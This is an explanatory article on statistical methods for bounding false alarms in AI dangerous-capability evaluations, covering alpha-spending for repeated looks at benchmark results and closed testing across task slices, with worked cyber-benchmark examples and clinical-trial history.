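# Repeated looks and many subgroups in AI capability evaluations: can group sequential and closed testing bound false alarms?

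## What is a false dangerous-capability alarm, and why do looks and slices multiply it?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help people cause serious harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or making a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and independent evaluators run them too. Many leading companies have committed to regular testing, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a common standard for reporting the results.

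*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a skill as dangerous only if it clearly lowers some obstacle that now stands between a person and a plausible way of causing harm. Developers therefore set capability thresholds, the levels of performance at which they treat a model as having the dangerous capability. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes thresholds as triggers for further scrutiny, for safeguards, or for limits on development and release. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in September 2026, its first model with that rating, the company restricted the released version to defensive uses, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開* (2026). A false alarm can therefore hold back a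 model unnecessarily, and a missed alarm can lead to the release of a model that should have been held back.

Some developers set an earlier warning level below the threshold itself. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "alert thresholds", which flag that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold by solving 11 of the 12 hardest challenges on Google's cyber benchmark. It then solved none of 13 newer and more realistic challenges from start to finish, and Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level. The alert could be called a false alarm in the ordinary sense, but it can be explained without luck. Google sets the alert threshold low on purpose, and the older challenges had become too easy to separate a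 strong model from a dangerous one. Corrections for repeated testing would not have prevented the alert, because they address a narrower error, in which a model's real success rate on the tasks is at or below the threshold and a lucky run of results makes it look higher.

### From a score to an alarm

A benchmark score is based on a sample of tasks, so a model that solves 23% of one batch might solve 19% of another batch of the same difficulty. Its *true success rate* is the share it would solve of an unlimited supply of such tasks under the same elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing effort and fine-tuning that evaluators use to bring out what it can do. Evaluators can't observe the true rate directly, so they have to judge it from the sample.

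The standard way to decide is a hypothesis test. The evaluator starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that the true success rate is at or below the threshold, and rejects it only if the results would be very surprising if it were true. The *p-value* is the probability that a model exactly at the threshold would score at least as high as the observed score. If the p-value is below a level α that the evaluator chose beforehand, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis, and this rejection is the *alarm*.

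Two mistakes are possible. A *false alarm* (statisticians say "type I error") is a rejection when the true rate is at or below the threshold. A *missed capability* ("type II error") is a failure to reject when the true rate is above it. The *power* of a test is its probability of raising an alarm when the true rate exceeds the threshold by a stated amount. When power is low, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the true rate is at or below the threshold, so clearing a model requires rejecting the opposite hypothesis, that its true rate is at or above the threshold. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) treats a missed capability as the worse mistake, but the definitions here follow clinical trial methods, which bound false alarms first.

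### A running example

Suppose evaluators run a suite of 400 cyber tasks, F, with a threshold of 20% success. A *slice* is any part of a benchmark that evaluators test on its own. This suite has two equal slices: exploit development (A), which is writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and network intrusion (B). The evaluators analyse the results after 100, 200, 300 and 400 tasks, drawn evenly from the two slices. Each analysis at which they could raise an alarm is a *look*. They want to keep the total probability of a false alarm at or below 0.025, and they use a one-sided test, in which only high scores count as evidence against the null hypothesis.

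For a score p̂ on n tasks the usual test statistic is

$$Z = \frac{\hat p - 0.20}{\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.80 / n}}$$

which says how many standard errors the score lies above the threshold. For a single test at level 0.025 the evaluators raise an alarm when Z exceeds 1.96. If they applied that rule at every look, with no correction, the scores needed for an alarm would be these:

| Look | Tasks done (A + B) | Whole suite F | Slice A or B |
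|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 + 50 | 27.8% | 31.1% |
| 2 | 100 + 100 | 25.5% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 150 + 150 | 24.5% | 26.4% |
| 4 | 200 + 200 | 23.9% | 25.5% |

These figures and the arithmetic below use the normal approximation. The exact binomial calculation requires 97 successes out of 400, slightly more than the approximation's 96.

Smaller samples need higher scores to raise an alarm, and they also miss more cases where the true rate is over the threshold. Suppose the true rate is 25% everywhere, five points over the threshold. A single test on all 400 tasks has about 69% power, while a single test on one slice of 200 tasks has about 43%. Differences between rare events are much harder to detect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculated that HarmBench, a suite of 400 adversarial prompts, has only 18.7% power to distinguish a model that gives harmful answers 1% of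 the time from one that does so 0.5% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts per model. Any correction for multiple testing requires stronger evidence for an alarm, so an evaluation that starts with little power can end up with almost none.

### What repeated looks do

A model whose true rate is exactly 20% might have a running score of 28% after the first hundred tasks and 21% by the end. A single test at the end would raise no alarm. Evaluators who check after every hundred tasks and act on the first score above the alarm threshold would already have raised one, and might never run the later tasks that would have corrected it.

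Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this effect in 1969 for binomial, normal and exponential data. With five equally spaced looks, each at the two-sided 5% level and with no correction, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%. The chance keeps rising, though more slowly. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) puts it at 37% for a hundred looks and 53% for a thousand, and with unlimited looks a false positive is certain eventually. McPherson brought the main 1969 results to doctors in a 1974 note in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

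The increase would be steeper if each look used entirely new data. For k independent tests at level α, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^k$$

which for five tests at 5% comes to 23%. Successive looks at one growing data set overlap, so they tend to be wrong together. In the running example the test statistics at the third and fourth looks have a correlation of 0.87, and even the first and fourth have one of 0.5. Spacing matters for the same reason. Course slides from the University of Washington (2023) give the extreme case of looks after 10 and 10,000 observations, which share so little data that the error is nearly the full 9.75% for two independent tests; two evenly spaced looks give 8.3%.

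The same slides give a two-sided false-alarm rate of 12.6% for four evenly spaced looks. A capability alarm concerns only high scores, so the one-sided rate applies. That rate is very close to half the two-sided one, because a series of results almost never crosses both the upper and the lower line. Four uncorrected looks at the whole suite therefore raise the false-alarm rate from the intended 2.5% to about 6.3%.

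### What slices add

Slices multiply the chances of a false alarm differently than repeated looks do, because separate slices contain separate tasks. In cyber testing, the Frontier Model Forum lists six skills that evaluators test, from reconnaissance to network operations, and Google sorts its benchmark by four skill areas and by difficulty. Four skills at three levels of difficulty would make twelve slices.

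Suppose a model sits exactly at the threshold on all twelve slices, and the evaluators test each at 0.025. If the slices are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at a single look is 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26%. If the evaluators look four times, each slice has a 6.3% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one in the whole campaign is then 1 − 0.937¹², or about 54%, even if the evaluators believe their error rate is 2.5%.

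Correlation between slices lowers this. At the far end, twelve slices that always rose and fell together would amount to one slice, with a 6.3% chance over four looks. Real suites fall somewhere between, most obviously where slices overlap: a "hard tasks" slice and a "network intrusion" slice both contain the hard network tasks. (Independence is the worst case only among tests that tend to err in the same direction. If luck on one slice went with bad luck on another, the single-look figure could approach the plain sum, 12 × 0.025 = 30%.)

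In the running example, A and B share no tasks, but F consists of both, so its test statistic has a correlation of about 0.71 with that of each slice. Testing all three once, after 400 tasks, gives a false-alarm chance of 5.8%, compared with 7.3% for three independent tests. With all four looks, the chance is between 12%, the chance from A and B alone, and 19%, the sum of the three separate chances.

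These percentages are upper limits, because they assume a model whose true rate is exactly at the threshold. At a true rate of 18%, a single test of the full suite raises a false alarm about one time in a thousand. The inflation matters for models close to the threshold, where a developer has a real decision to make.

### Which error rate to control

Any claim that a campaign's false-alarm rate is under control must specify which hypotheses it covers. This set is called the *family*. In the running example, the family contains the three hypotheses that the true rate is at or below 20% on A, on B and on F. The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is the probability of falsely rejecting at least one hypothesis in the family, at any look. It rose to 54% in the campaign with twelve slices. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms raised. It is more lenient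 than the FWER, and suits a researcher screening many leads better than a company for which one alarm may change a release.

Evaluators of AI systems have begun to treat pass marks this way. *RISED* (2026), a framework for checking medical decision-support systems before deployment, runs a one-sided test of each criterion against its threshold. It corrects the results across all the criteria together, because otherwise the chance of failing a sound system on at least one criterion would exceed 5%.

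Control of the FWER can be weak or strong. *Weak* control holds only when every null hypothesis in the family is true, meaning the model is at or below the threshold on everything. *Strong* control holds whichever null hypotheses are true. Suppose evaluators test the whole suite at 0.025 and, only if that test rejects, test each of the twelve slices at an uncorrected 0.025. This gives weak control, because evaluators reach the slices at most 2.5% of the time when the model is nowhere above the threshold. It doesn't give strong control. If a model is exactly at the threshold on eight slices and far enough above it on the other four that the suite-wide test nearly always rejects, the evaluators almost always go on to the slices, and the chance of a false alarm on at least one of the eight is about 18%. Models tend to be better at some cyber skills than at others, so an evaluation campaign needs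 strong control if its alarms are meant to identify where a model is dangerous.

### One model, or several?

The figures for repeated looks all assume that the model and elicitation stay fixed while tasks accumulate. The true success rate is then the same at every look, so the null hypothesis is either true at all four looks or false at all four. Each look adds new results to those already analysed, as in a clinical trial where statisticians analyse the results for one drug several times as patients enrol.

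Much capability testing covers a series of *checkpoints*, versions of a model saved during or after training, rather than one fixed model. Further training can change what the model is able to do, so each checkpoint has its own true rate and its own null hypothesis. An alarm on June's version may be correct even though the same alarm on March's version would have been false. Pooling the two versions' results would estimate an average of their rates, not the rate of either one. The chance of a false alarm is also different. Four checkpoints, all exactly at the threshold and each tested once on fresh tasks, give a 9.6% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 6.3% for four looks at one model.

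Testing campaigns often mix repeated looks at one model with tests of different versions. The Frontier Model Forum says cyber tests are commonly run before any safeguards, after safeguards, and as close to release as possible to catch gains from late training. Google ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It then judged from other measurements that the final version had not materially changed, did limited extra testing, and used the earlier results to inform its decision about the released model. The extra tests were a further look at one model if the two versions had the same abilities, but otherwise they were the only direct evidence on the released model.

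## How does alpha-spending bound the error of repeated looks?

Evaluators who test one fixed model in batches can keep the total false-alarm probability at 2.5%, however often they look, by requiring a higher score at each look than a single test would need. Statisticians call such plans *group sequential* designs because an analysis follows each group of data. Many sets of higher scores would give the same total, and alpha-spending is a way to choose among them. The evaluators decide in advance how much of the allowed error probability α to use by each stage of data collection, then calculate the scores that use exactly that much.

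### The correlation between looks

The calculation starts from a model exactly at the threshold, with a true rate of 20% on the 400 cyber tasks. Let X_i be 1 if the model solves task i and 0 if it doesn't. A single result then has a standard deviation of √(0.20 × 0.80) = 0.40. After n of the N = 400 planned tasks, the *information fraction* is t = n/N, which equals 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1 at the four looks. The cumulative statistic is

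$$B(t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{X_i - 0.20}{0.40}$$

Each solved task raises B by 0.1 and each unsolved task lowers it by 0.025, so at a 20% success rate the gains and losses cancel on average. Dividing B(t) by √t gives the usual test statistic, Z(t) = B(t)/√t.

B is easier to work with because it only accumulates. Its change between two looks depends on the tasks run between them and on nothing earlier, a property called *independent increments*. The variance of B(t) is t. For two looks at s < t, B(t) is B(s) plus an independent part, so the covariance of B(s) and B(t) is just the variance of B(s), which is s. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the looks:

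$$\text{corr}\{Z(s), Z(t)\} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s}\,\sqrt{t}} = \sqrt{s/t}$$

This is where the correlations of 0.87 (third and fourth looks) and 0.5 (first and fourth) came from. In large samples, the Z values follow a joint normal distribution, which these correlations determine completely. According to the University of Washington slides, the same distribution holds for many kinds of data, including averages, proportions and survival times, as long as analysts measure information properly. Boundaries that statisticians worked out for drug trials therefore also apply to a benchmark score, provided the tasks are independent.

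The error inflation depends only on the ratio s/t, not on the amount of data. Under the normal approximation, uncorrected looks after 10, 20, 30 and 40 tasks would inflate the error as much as looks after 100, 200, 300 and 400. Proschan, Lan and Wittes (2006), in *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials*, conclude that very early looks cause most of the trouble.

### Calculating the boundaries

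Suppose the evaluators decide to spend amounts a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄ of error at the four looks, for a total of 0.025. The first boundary is the value c₁ that Z exceeds with probability a₁, which they can find in a normal table.

The second look takes more work, because some series of results have already raised an alarm and must not count again. The evaluators take the distribution of B at the first look, cut off everything above the first boundary, and spread what remains by the random change that the next 100 tasks will add. They then place the second boundary so that the probability above it is a₂. Reboussin, DeMets and colleagues, in *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method*, give the general step. If f_k is the density of B at look k among series that have not yet crossed, and b_k is the boundary for B, then

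$$f_k(x) = \int_{-\infty}^{b_{k-1}} f_{k-1}(u)\, \frac{1}{\sqrt{t_k - t_{k-1}}}\, \phi\!\left(\frac{x-u}{\sqrt{t_k - t_{k-1}}}\right) du$$

where φ is the standard normal density. The area under f_k above b_k must equal a_k, and the boundary for Z is b_k/√t_k. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe got their error rates for uncorrected looks from the same recursion. Solving it for the boundaries instead takes a computer a moment.

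A series of results can cross a boundary for the first time only once, so the total probability of a false alarm is exactly the sum of the four amounts. If the true rate is below 20%, B tends to drift downward and the probability is smaller.

### Constant and falling boundaries

The 0.025 still has to be divided among the looks. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same Z boundary at every look. For five equally spaced looks at the two-sided 0.05 level, or equivalently the one-sided 0.025 level, that boundary is 2.41. The drawback is that a Z of 2.2 at the final look is not significant, though it would be in a single test. The University of Washington slides note that Pocock himself recommends against the procedure.

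In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed keeping the boundary constant for B instead. Since Z = B/√t, the boundary for Z falls over five looks from 4.56 to 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. An early alarm therefore needs much stronger evidence than a late one, and the last boundary is close to the 1.96 used in an ordinary test with a single look.

An older, simpler rule by the statistician J. L. Haybittle sets the boundary for Z at 3 for every look except the last, where it is 1.96. This inflates the error slightly, and the sudden drop in the boundary can cause an alarm just after results that are evidence against one. Suppose a model solves 80 of the first 300 cyber tasks. Z is 2.89, so there is no alarm. The model then solves only 17 of the last 100, which is below the threshold rate. Z falls to 2.13 for the total of 97 out of 400, but that is above 1.96, so the evaluators raise an alarm.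 This can't happen with a constant boundary for B, because the cumulative sum has to rise to reach a line it was below. According to Proschan and colleagues, O'Brien and Fleming's boundary makes early stopping as hard as possible without allowing this kind of reversal.

### The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial

Both Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's methods require a fixed number of looks with equal amounts of new data between them. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, describe a trial in which this was hard to arrange. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial randomly assigned 3,837 patients to the drug propranolol or a placebo and compared deaths. An independent monitoring board planned seven reviews and adopted O'Brien and Fleming's boundary from a prepublication copy of their paper. The board liked this boundary because it would not increase the sample size and because the first patients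 in a trial are not always typical of later ones.

At the fifth review the test statistic came close to the boundary without crossing it. At the sixth, in October 1981, it was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23. The board still debated whether to stop, because the drug clearly worked for three years but ending the trial would leave its effect at five years unknown. The board decided that the results had to be made public and stopped the trial almost a year early.

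Critics later pointed out that the trial had not met the method's assumptions, because the board met by the calendar and deaths did not arrive at an even rate. *Survival Superiority Two-Sample*, a course exercise based on the trial, gives cumulative counts of 77, 126, 177, 247 and 318 deaths for the second to sixth reviews, so the number of new deaths between reviews ranged from 49 to 71. Simulations suggested that this unevenness had done little harm to O'Brien and Fleming's boundary. Extra meetings would have been a harder problem, because the plan contained no boundary for a review between the fifth and sixth, or for another one a month after the sixth.

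### Spending functions

Gordon Lan and David DeMets, who had worked on the statistics of the trial, found a way to supply one. Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, replaced the list of boundaries with a function α*(t), which gives the total error spent by information fraction t. It starts at 0 and rises to α at t = 1. Whenever a look takes place, the amount available for it is the increase in the function since the previous look:

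$$a_k = \alpha^*(t_k) - \alpha^*(t_{k-1})$$

The recursion then turns a_k into a boundary using the times of past and current looks, but no information about future ones.

The most common spending function imitates O'Brien and Fleming's boundary. Imagine looking continuously, with an alarm as soon as B reaches a flat line at height h. When a path of B reaches the line, it is equally likely to be above or below it at any later time. The probability of having reached the line by time t is therefore twice the probability of being above it at time t, or 2{1 − Φ(h/√t)}, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this equal to α at t = 1 gives h = z_{α/2}, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2, and the function is

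$$\alpha^*_{OF}(t) = 2\left\{1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right\}$$

For α = 0.025, z_{α/2} is 2.2414.

Pocock's boundary has no continuous version, because its constant grows without limit as the number of looks increases. Lan and DeMets instead chose a logarithmic curve that gives similar boundaries for a moderate number of looks, and they added a straight line as a compromise:

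$$\alpha^*_{P}(t) = \alpha \ln\{1 + (e-1)t\} \qquad\qquad \alpha^*_{L}(t) = \alpha t$$

Halfway through data collection, the O'Brien-Fleming-type function has spent 6% of the allowed error, the straight line 50% and the Pocock-type function 62%. Lan and DeMets compared the resulting Z boundaries with the original ones for five equally spaced looks at the one-sided 0.025 level:

| Method | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
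|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien-Fleming, original | 4.56 | 3.23 | 2.63 | 2.28 | 2.04 |
| O'Brien-Fleming-type spending | 4.90 | 3.35 | 2.68 | 2.29 | 2.03 |
| Pocock, original | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| Pocock-type spending | 2.44 | 2.43 | 2.41 | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| Straight-line spending | 2.58 | 2.49 | 2.41 | 2.34 | 2.28 |

### The whole cyber suite, with four looks

Suppose the evaluators use the O'Brien-Fleming-type function for the whole suite F. At the first look t is 0.25, and the formula gives 2{1 − Φ(2.2414/0.5)}, or about 0.000007. The Z value that leaves this much probability above it is 4.33. On 100 tasks one standard error is 4 percentage points, so an alarm needs a score of 20% + 4.33 × 4%, or about 37%. The later looks follow in the same way, with the recursion supplying the boundaries:

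| Look | Tasks | Error spent so far | Z needed | Score needed | Score needed with no correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.000007 | 4.33 | 37.3% | 27.8% |
| 2 | 200 | 0.0015 | 2.96 | 28.4% | 25.5% |
| 3 | 300 | 0.0097 | 2.36 | 25.4% | 24.5% |
| 4 | 400 | 0.025 | 2.01 | 24.0% | 23.9% |

Under this plan, the model whose score fell from 28% on the first hundred tasks to 21% by the end never triggers an alarm. At the last look, the correction raises the number of solved tasks needed for an alarm from 96 to 97.

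The final boundary can be as low as 2.01 because the looks share data, so their results are correlated. At the last look the evaluators have about 0.015 of alpha left, but a Z of 2.01 corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.022. Many of the unlucky series that end above 2.01 would already have raised an alarm at an earlier look, and each series counts only once. If the evaluators ignored the correlation and tested at 0.015, they would need a Z of about 2.16.

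Under this plan, even unlimited looks raise the alarm threshold only slightly. Lan, Rosenberger and Lachin (1993), in *Use of spending functions for occasional or continuous monitoring of data*, extended the approach to continuous monitoring. Evaluators who checked after every task could raise an alarm whenever B reached 2.24, which at 400 tasks means a score of 24.5%, or 98 solved tasks.

The normal approximation is weakest at the first look. SAS's *The SEQDESIGN Procedure*, the manual for a program that calculates these boundaries, notes that the method assumes a large sample for pass/fail data. A score above 37.3% on 100 tasks requires at least 38 successes. If the true success rate is 20%, the exact binomial probability of that result is about 0.000025, more than three times the planned amount. This excess is tiny compared with the total error limit of 0.025, but it would matter more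 for a Pocock-type plan, which spends much more of its error at early looks, when samples are small. Evaluators can keep the exact error at the first look within the planned amount by requiring 40 successes.

### What evaluators must fix in advance

Evaluators must choose the spending function before they see any results and state how much information they plan to collect in total. They don't have to fix the number or timing of looks, although the University of Washington slides advise planning both. If the evaluators in the example instead looked after 80, 200 and 400 tasks, the boundaries would be 4.88, 2.96 and 1.97, which Proschan and colleagues calculated for those information fractions.

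Trials often misjudge the total number of events they will observe. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested drugs for irregular heartbeat, the monitoring board first expected 425 sudden deaths and cardiac arrests, then revised this to 300. The revision meant that the 48 events seen by April 1989 were 16% of the expected information instead of 11%. Such a change affects how much error is available to spend at a look, but not the correlation between looks, which depends only on the ratio of their event counts. Boards that distrust their estimate of the total can spend error by calendar time and still calculate correlations from the observed events.

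A benchmark avoids this problem as long as its number of tasks stays fixed. By 400 tasks the evaluators have spent the whole 0.025. If the score falls one task short of the boundary and they add 200 tasks to test again, any further chance of a false alarm raises the total probability of one above 0.025.

### Looks timed by the results

Evaluators can time their looks freely only if they don't base the timing on the results so far. Suppose they see 27.5% after 200 tasks, just short of the 28.4% needed, and decide to look again after 220 tasks instead of 300. The spending function gives a boundary for 220 tasks, but the recursion sets it by averaging over all the scores that had not yet crossed a boundary. These evaluators look at 220 tasks only when the score is already high, so their chance of a false alarm there is larger than the calculated one.

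How much the error grows when an analyst uses the results to time the looks depends on the spending function. DeMets and Lan report that Proschan, Follmann and Waclawiw found in 1992 that someone who tries hard to abuse a spending function can double the error, from 2.5% to 5% in the example. The increase is far smaller with the commonly used functions. When the same researchers simulated an analyst who deliberately timed the next look to give the best chance of a rejection, the error rose by at most about 10%, from 2.5% to roughly 2.75%. Lan and DeMets had earlier tested a more ordinary case, in which the analyst doubled the number of remaining looks whenever the statistic came within 20% of the boundary, and found that the error hardly changed. Functions that rise steeply just after a look are the exception, because an analyst with a promising result can wait briefly and gain a large amount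 of error to spend.

Proschan and colleagues show that, with the usual spending functions, a look taken very soon after another doesn't require an impossibly high score. Some trial board members have worried that it would, because there would be almost no new error to spend. With looks at information fractions of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, the O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary is 2.68 at the third look and only 2.71 at an extra look at 0.6001. The boundary barely rises because, with so little new data, a score that was below it at the third look has hardly any chance of rising even slightly above it.

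### The cost in power

For a given number of tasks, no plan with several looks can have more power than a single test at the end. In the example, if the true rate is 25%, the last look of the O'Brien-Fleming-type plan has 67% power on its own and a single test has 69%, so the power of the whole plan is between 67% and 69%.

Pocock's boundary adds much more to the required sample size than O'Brien and Fleming's. Proschan and colleagues calculated that, to keep 80% power, a trial with four looks must be 2% larger with O'Brien and Fleming's boundary and 20% larger with Pocock's. If a single test would need 400 tasks, four looks would need 408 with O'Brien and Fleming's boundary and 480 with Pocock's.

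These figures are for the maximum number of tasks, and a plan that spends error early will often stop well before reaching it. Ham, Jasin and Zhao (2026), in *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, searched directly for the boundaries that minimise the average sample size when the effect is real. Their best designs usually spent error aggressively at the start, and needed 25–35% fewer observations on average than O'Brien and Fleming's boundary and 5–10% fewer than Pocock's. Medical researchers usually prefer high early boundaries, but they are optimising for something other than average sample size. Evaluators have a reason to spend early if each task is expensive and they would really stop at an alarm, but if they intend to run the full suite anyway, they lose power at the final look without saving any tasks.

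In the running example, a model with a true rate of 25% has about a 13% chance of raising an alarm by 200 tasks and at least a 43% chance by 300. The O'Brien-Fleming-type plan can still give an early warning, though rarely in the first half of the evaluation.

### Why the score at an alarm is too high

Even when the false-alarm rate is controlled, the score at the time of an alarm tends to overstate the model's ability. An alarm at the second look requires a score of at least 28.4%. If the true rate is 25%, every alarm at that look comes with a score more than three points too high, and the average score among those alarms is about 30%. The exaggeration would be worse at the first look, where an alarm requires at least 37.3%.

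Selective stopping makes the reported score too high on average, even though each batch of tasks is unbiased. When the first half of the results is unusually high, the evaluators stop and report it alone. When it is unusually low, they continue, and the second half pulls the average back toward the true rate. Proschan and colleagues prove that this upward bias occurs under any one-sided plan of this kind.

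Evaluators can avoid the bias by always running all 400 tasks, even after an alarm, and reporting the final score. If that score drops below the boundary, the original rejection still stands in theory. DeMets and Lan point out that withdrawing the rejection can only lower the false-alarm probability, although it makes a missed capability more likely.

Evaluators who stop early can still report the uncertainty accurately. One method, the *repeated confidence interval*, replaces the usual 1.96 with the boundary at each look. Suppose a model solves 60 of the first 200 tasks, a score of 30%. The ordinary interval has a lower limit of 23.6%. With the boundary of 2.96, the lower limit is 20.4%, barely above the threshold.

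## How does closed testing bound the error across nested slices?

An alpha-spending plan bounds false alarms for one hypothesis. Evaluators who test the whole cyber suite and both slices have three, and a separate plan at 0.025 for each would allow a total false-alarm probability of up to 0.075. Closed testing is a general method for bringing the total back to 0.025. It is easiest to follow without repeated looks, so suppose the evaluators test only once, after all 400 tasks, and get these results:

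| Part of the suite | Tasks solved | Score | Z | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, exploit development | 56 of 200 | 28.0% | 2.83 | 0.0023 |
| B, network intrusion | 43 of 200 | 21.5% | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| F, whole suite | 99 of 400 | 24.75% | 2.38 | 0.0088 |

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides α by the number of hypotheses. Each of the three tests then has a level of 0.025/3, or 0.0083, and the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the three levels, which is 0.025. The evaluators raise an alarm on A but not on F, because F's p-value of 0.0088 is just above 0.0083. They would have raised an alarm on F if it had been the only test, at a level of 0.025.

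### The closure principle

Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel published the closure principle in 1976. It uses *intersection hypotheses*, which state that several null hypotheses are all true. The intersection A∩B, for example, states that the model is at or below the threshold on both slices. Koenig, Krasnozhon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed MCP‐Mod for Pairwise Comparisons of Several Doses With a Control*, set out the procedure in four steps:

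1. List the individual null hypotheses in the family.
2. Form every possible intersection of them.
3. Choose a test at level α for each intersection.
4. Reject an individual hypothesis only if the tests reject every intersection that contains it, including the hypothesis on its own.

The proof of strong control is short. Let T be the set of null hypotheses that are actually true. The evaluators don't know which ones these are, but a false alarm is always a rejection of some member of T. The procedure allows that rejection only if the evaluators also reject H_T, the intersection of everything in T. Since H_T is a true hypothesis, its test rejects it with probability at most α. Therefore

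$$P(\text{at least one false alarm}) \le P(\text{reject } H_T) \le \alpha$$

This holds for every possible T, which is what strong control means. It also holds for any correlation between the slices, as long as each intersection test is valid on its own.

In the example, the evaluators could test each intersection with a Bonferroni correction for the number of hypotheses in it:

| Intersection | Smallest p-value | Level | Reject? |
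|---|---|---|---|
| A∩B∩F | 0.0023 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| A∩B | 0.0023 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| A∩F | 0.0023 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| B∩F | 0.0088 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| A | 0.0023 | 0.025 | Yes |
| F | 0.0088 | 0.025 | Yes |
| B | 0.30 | 0.025 | No |

The closed test rejects every row that contains A and every row that contains F, so the evaluators raise alarms on both. The plain Bonferroni correction missed F because it always allows for three true hypotheses. The closed test allows for three only in the row where all three are true, and A's result is strong enough to reject that row. Exact binomial p-values (about 0.004, 0.32 and 0.012) lead to the same decisions under both methods.

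### Why every valid procedure is a closed test

There is no better correction outside closed testing, because any procedure with strong FWER control can be rewritten as a closed test. The closed test rejects an intersection whenever the original procedure rejects at least one hypothesis in it. If the intersection is true, all its members are true, so rejecting any of them is a false alarm, which the procedure makes with probability at most α. The intersection tests are therefore valid.

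The closed test built from these tests makes the same decisions as the original procedure. If the procedure rejects A, then by definition it rejects every intersection that contains A, so the closed test also rejects A. If the procedure doesn't reject A, then neither does the test of A on its own, so the closed test doesn't reject A.

*The Online Closure Principle* (Fischer, Bofill Roig and Brannath, 2022) gives both proofs for a more general setting, in which hypotheses arrive one at a time. *Only Closed Testing Procedures are Admissible for Controlling False Discovery Proportions* (Goeman, Hemerik and Solari, 2019) traces the original result to Sonnemann (1982) and Sonnemann and Finner (1988). This result means that evaluators can choose a correction by choosing the intersection tests.

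Those tests have to be valid in every case where the intersection hypothesis is true. Koenig and colleagues describe a trend test that fails this requirement. It compares a placebo with three doses of a drug and looks for a response that rises with the dose. If the lowest dose is very harmful and the two higher doses have no effect, the test almost always finds a rising trend, even though no dose is better than the placebo. A test for differences between slices would fail similarly. If a model solves 2% of one slice and 19% of the other, the test would easily detect the difference, even though the model is below the threshold on both.

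### Shortcuts for many slices

A closed test has to test every intersection of the hypotheses, counting each hypothesis on its own. Three hypotheses have seven intersections, and twelve hypotheses, one per slice, have 2¹² − 1, or 4,095. But several well-known procedures reach the same decisions as a closed test of the twelve slices in at most twelve steps.

*Holm's method* is a shortcut that gives the same result as the table above. The evaluators sort the p-values from smallest to largest. With k hypotheses, they compare the smallest with α/k, the next with α/(k − 1) and so on, and stop at the first one that is too large. In the example, A passes at 0.0083, F passes at 0.0125, and B fails at 0.025. The shortcut works because a p-value below α/k rejects every intersection that contains its hypothesis, since smaller intersections have more lenient levels. Only intersections of the other k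 − 1 hypotheses then remain to be tested.

In *fixed-sequence testing*, the evaluators choose an order before seeing the results, test each hypothesis at the full 0.025, and stop at the first one they fail to reject. To make any false alarm, they must reject the first true null hypothesis in the order, which happens with probability at most 0.025. The order affects which alarms are raised. In the example, the order A, F, B gives alarms on A and F, but if B goes first, testing stops there with no alarms, even though A's p-value is 0.0023.

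Weighted graphs include both methods as special cases. *Graphical approaches for multiple comparison procedures* (Bretz, Posch and colleagues, 2011) describes graphs in which each hypothesis starts with a share of α. When a hypothesis is rejected, the arrows leaving it show what fraction of its share passes to each of the others. Evaluators who care most about the whole suite could give F 0.0125 and each slice 0.00625. Each slice could then pass its full share to F if rejected, and F could split its share equally between the slices.

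With these shares, A's p-value of 0.0023 is below 0.00625, so the evaluators reject A and its share moves to F, which now has 0.01875. F's p-value of 0.0088 is below that, so they reject F as well. B then has the whole 0.025, but its p-value of 0.30 is far above that, so they do not reject B.

B gets everything because the evaluators redraw the arrows after each rejection. If g_lk is the fraction that passes from l to k, removing hypothesis j changes the shares and arrows to

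$$\alpha_l \leftarrow \alpha_l + \alpha_j\, g_{jl} \qquad\qquad g_{lk} \leftarrow \frac{g_{lk} + g_{lj}\,g_{jk}}{1 - g_{lj}\,g_{jl}}$$

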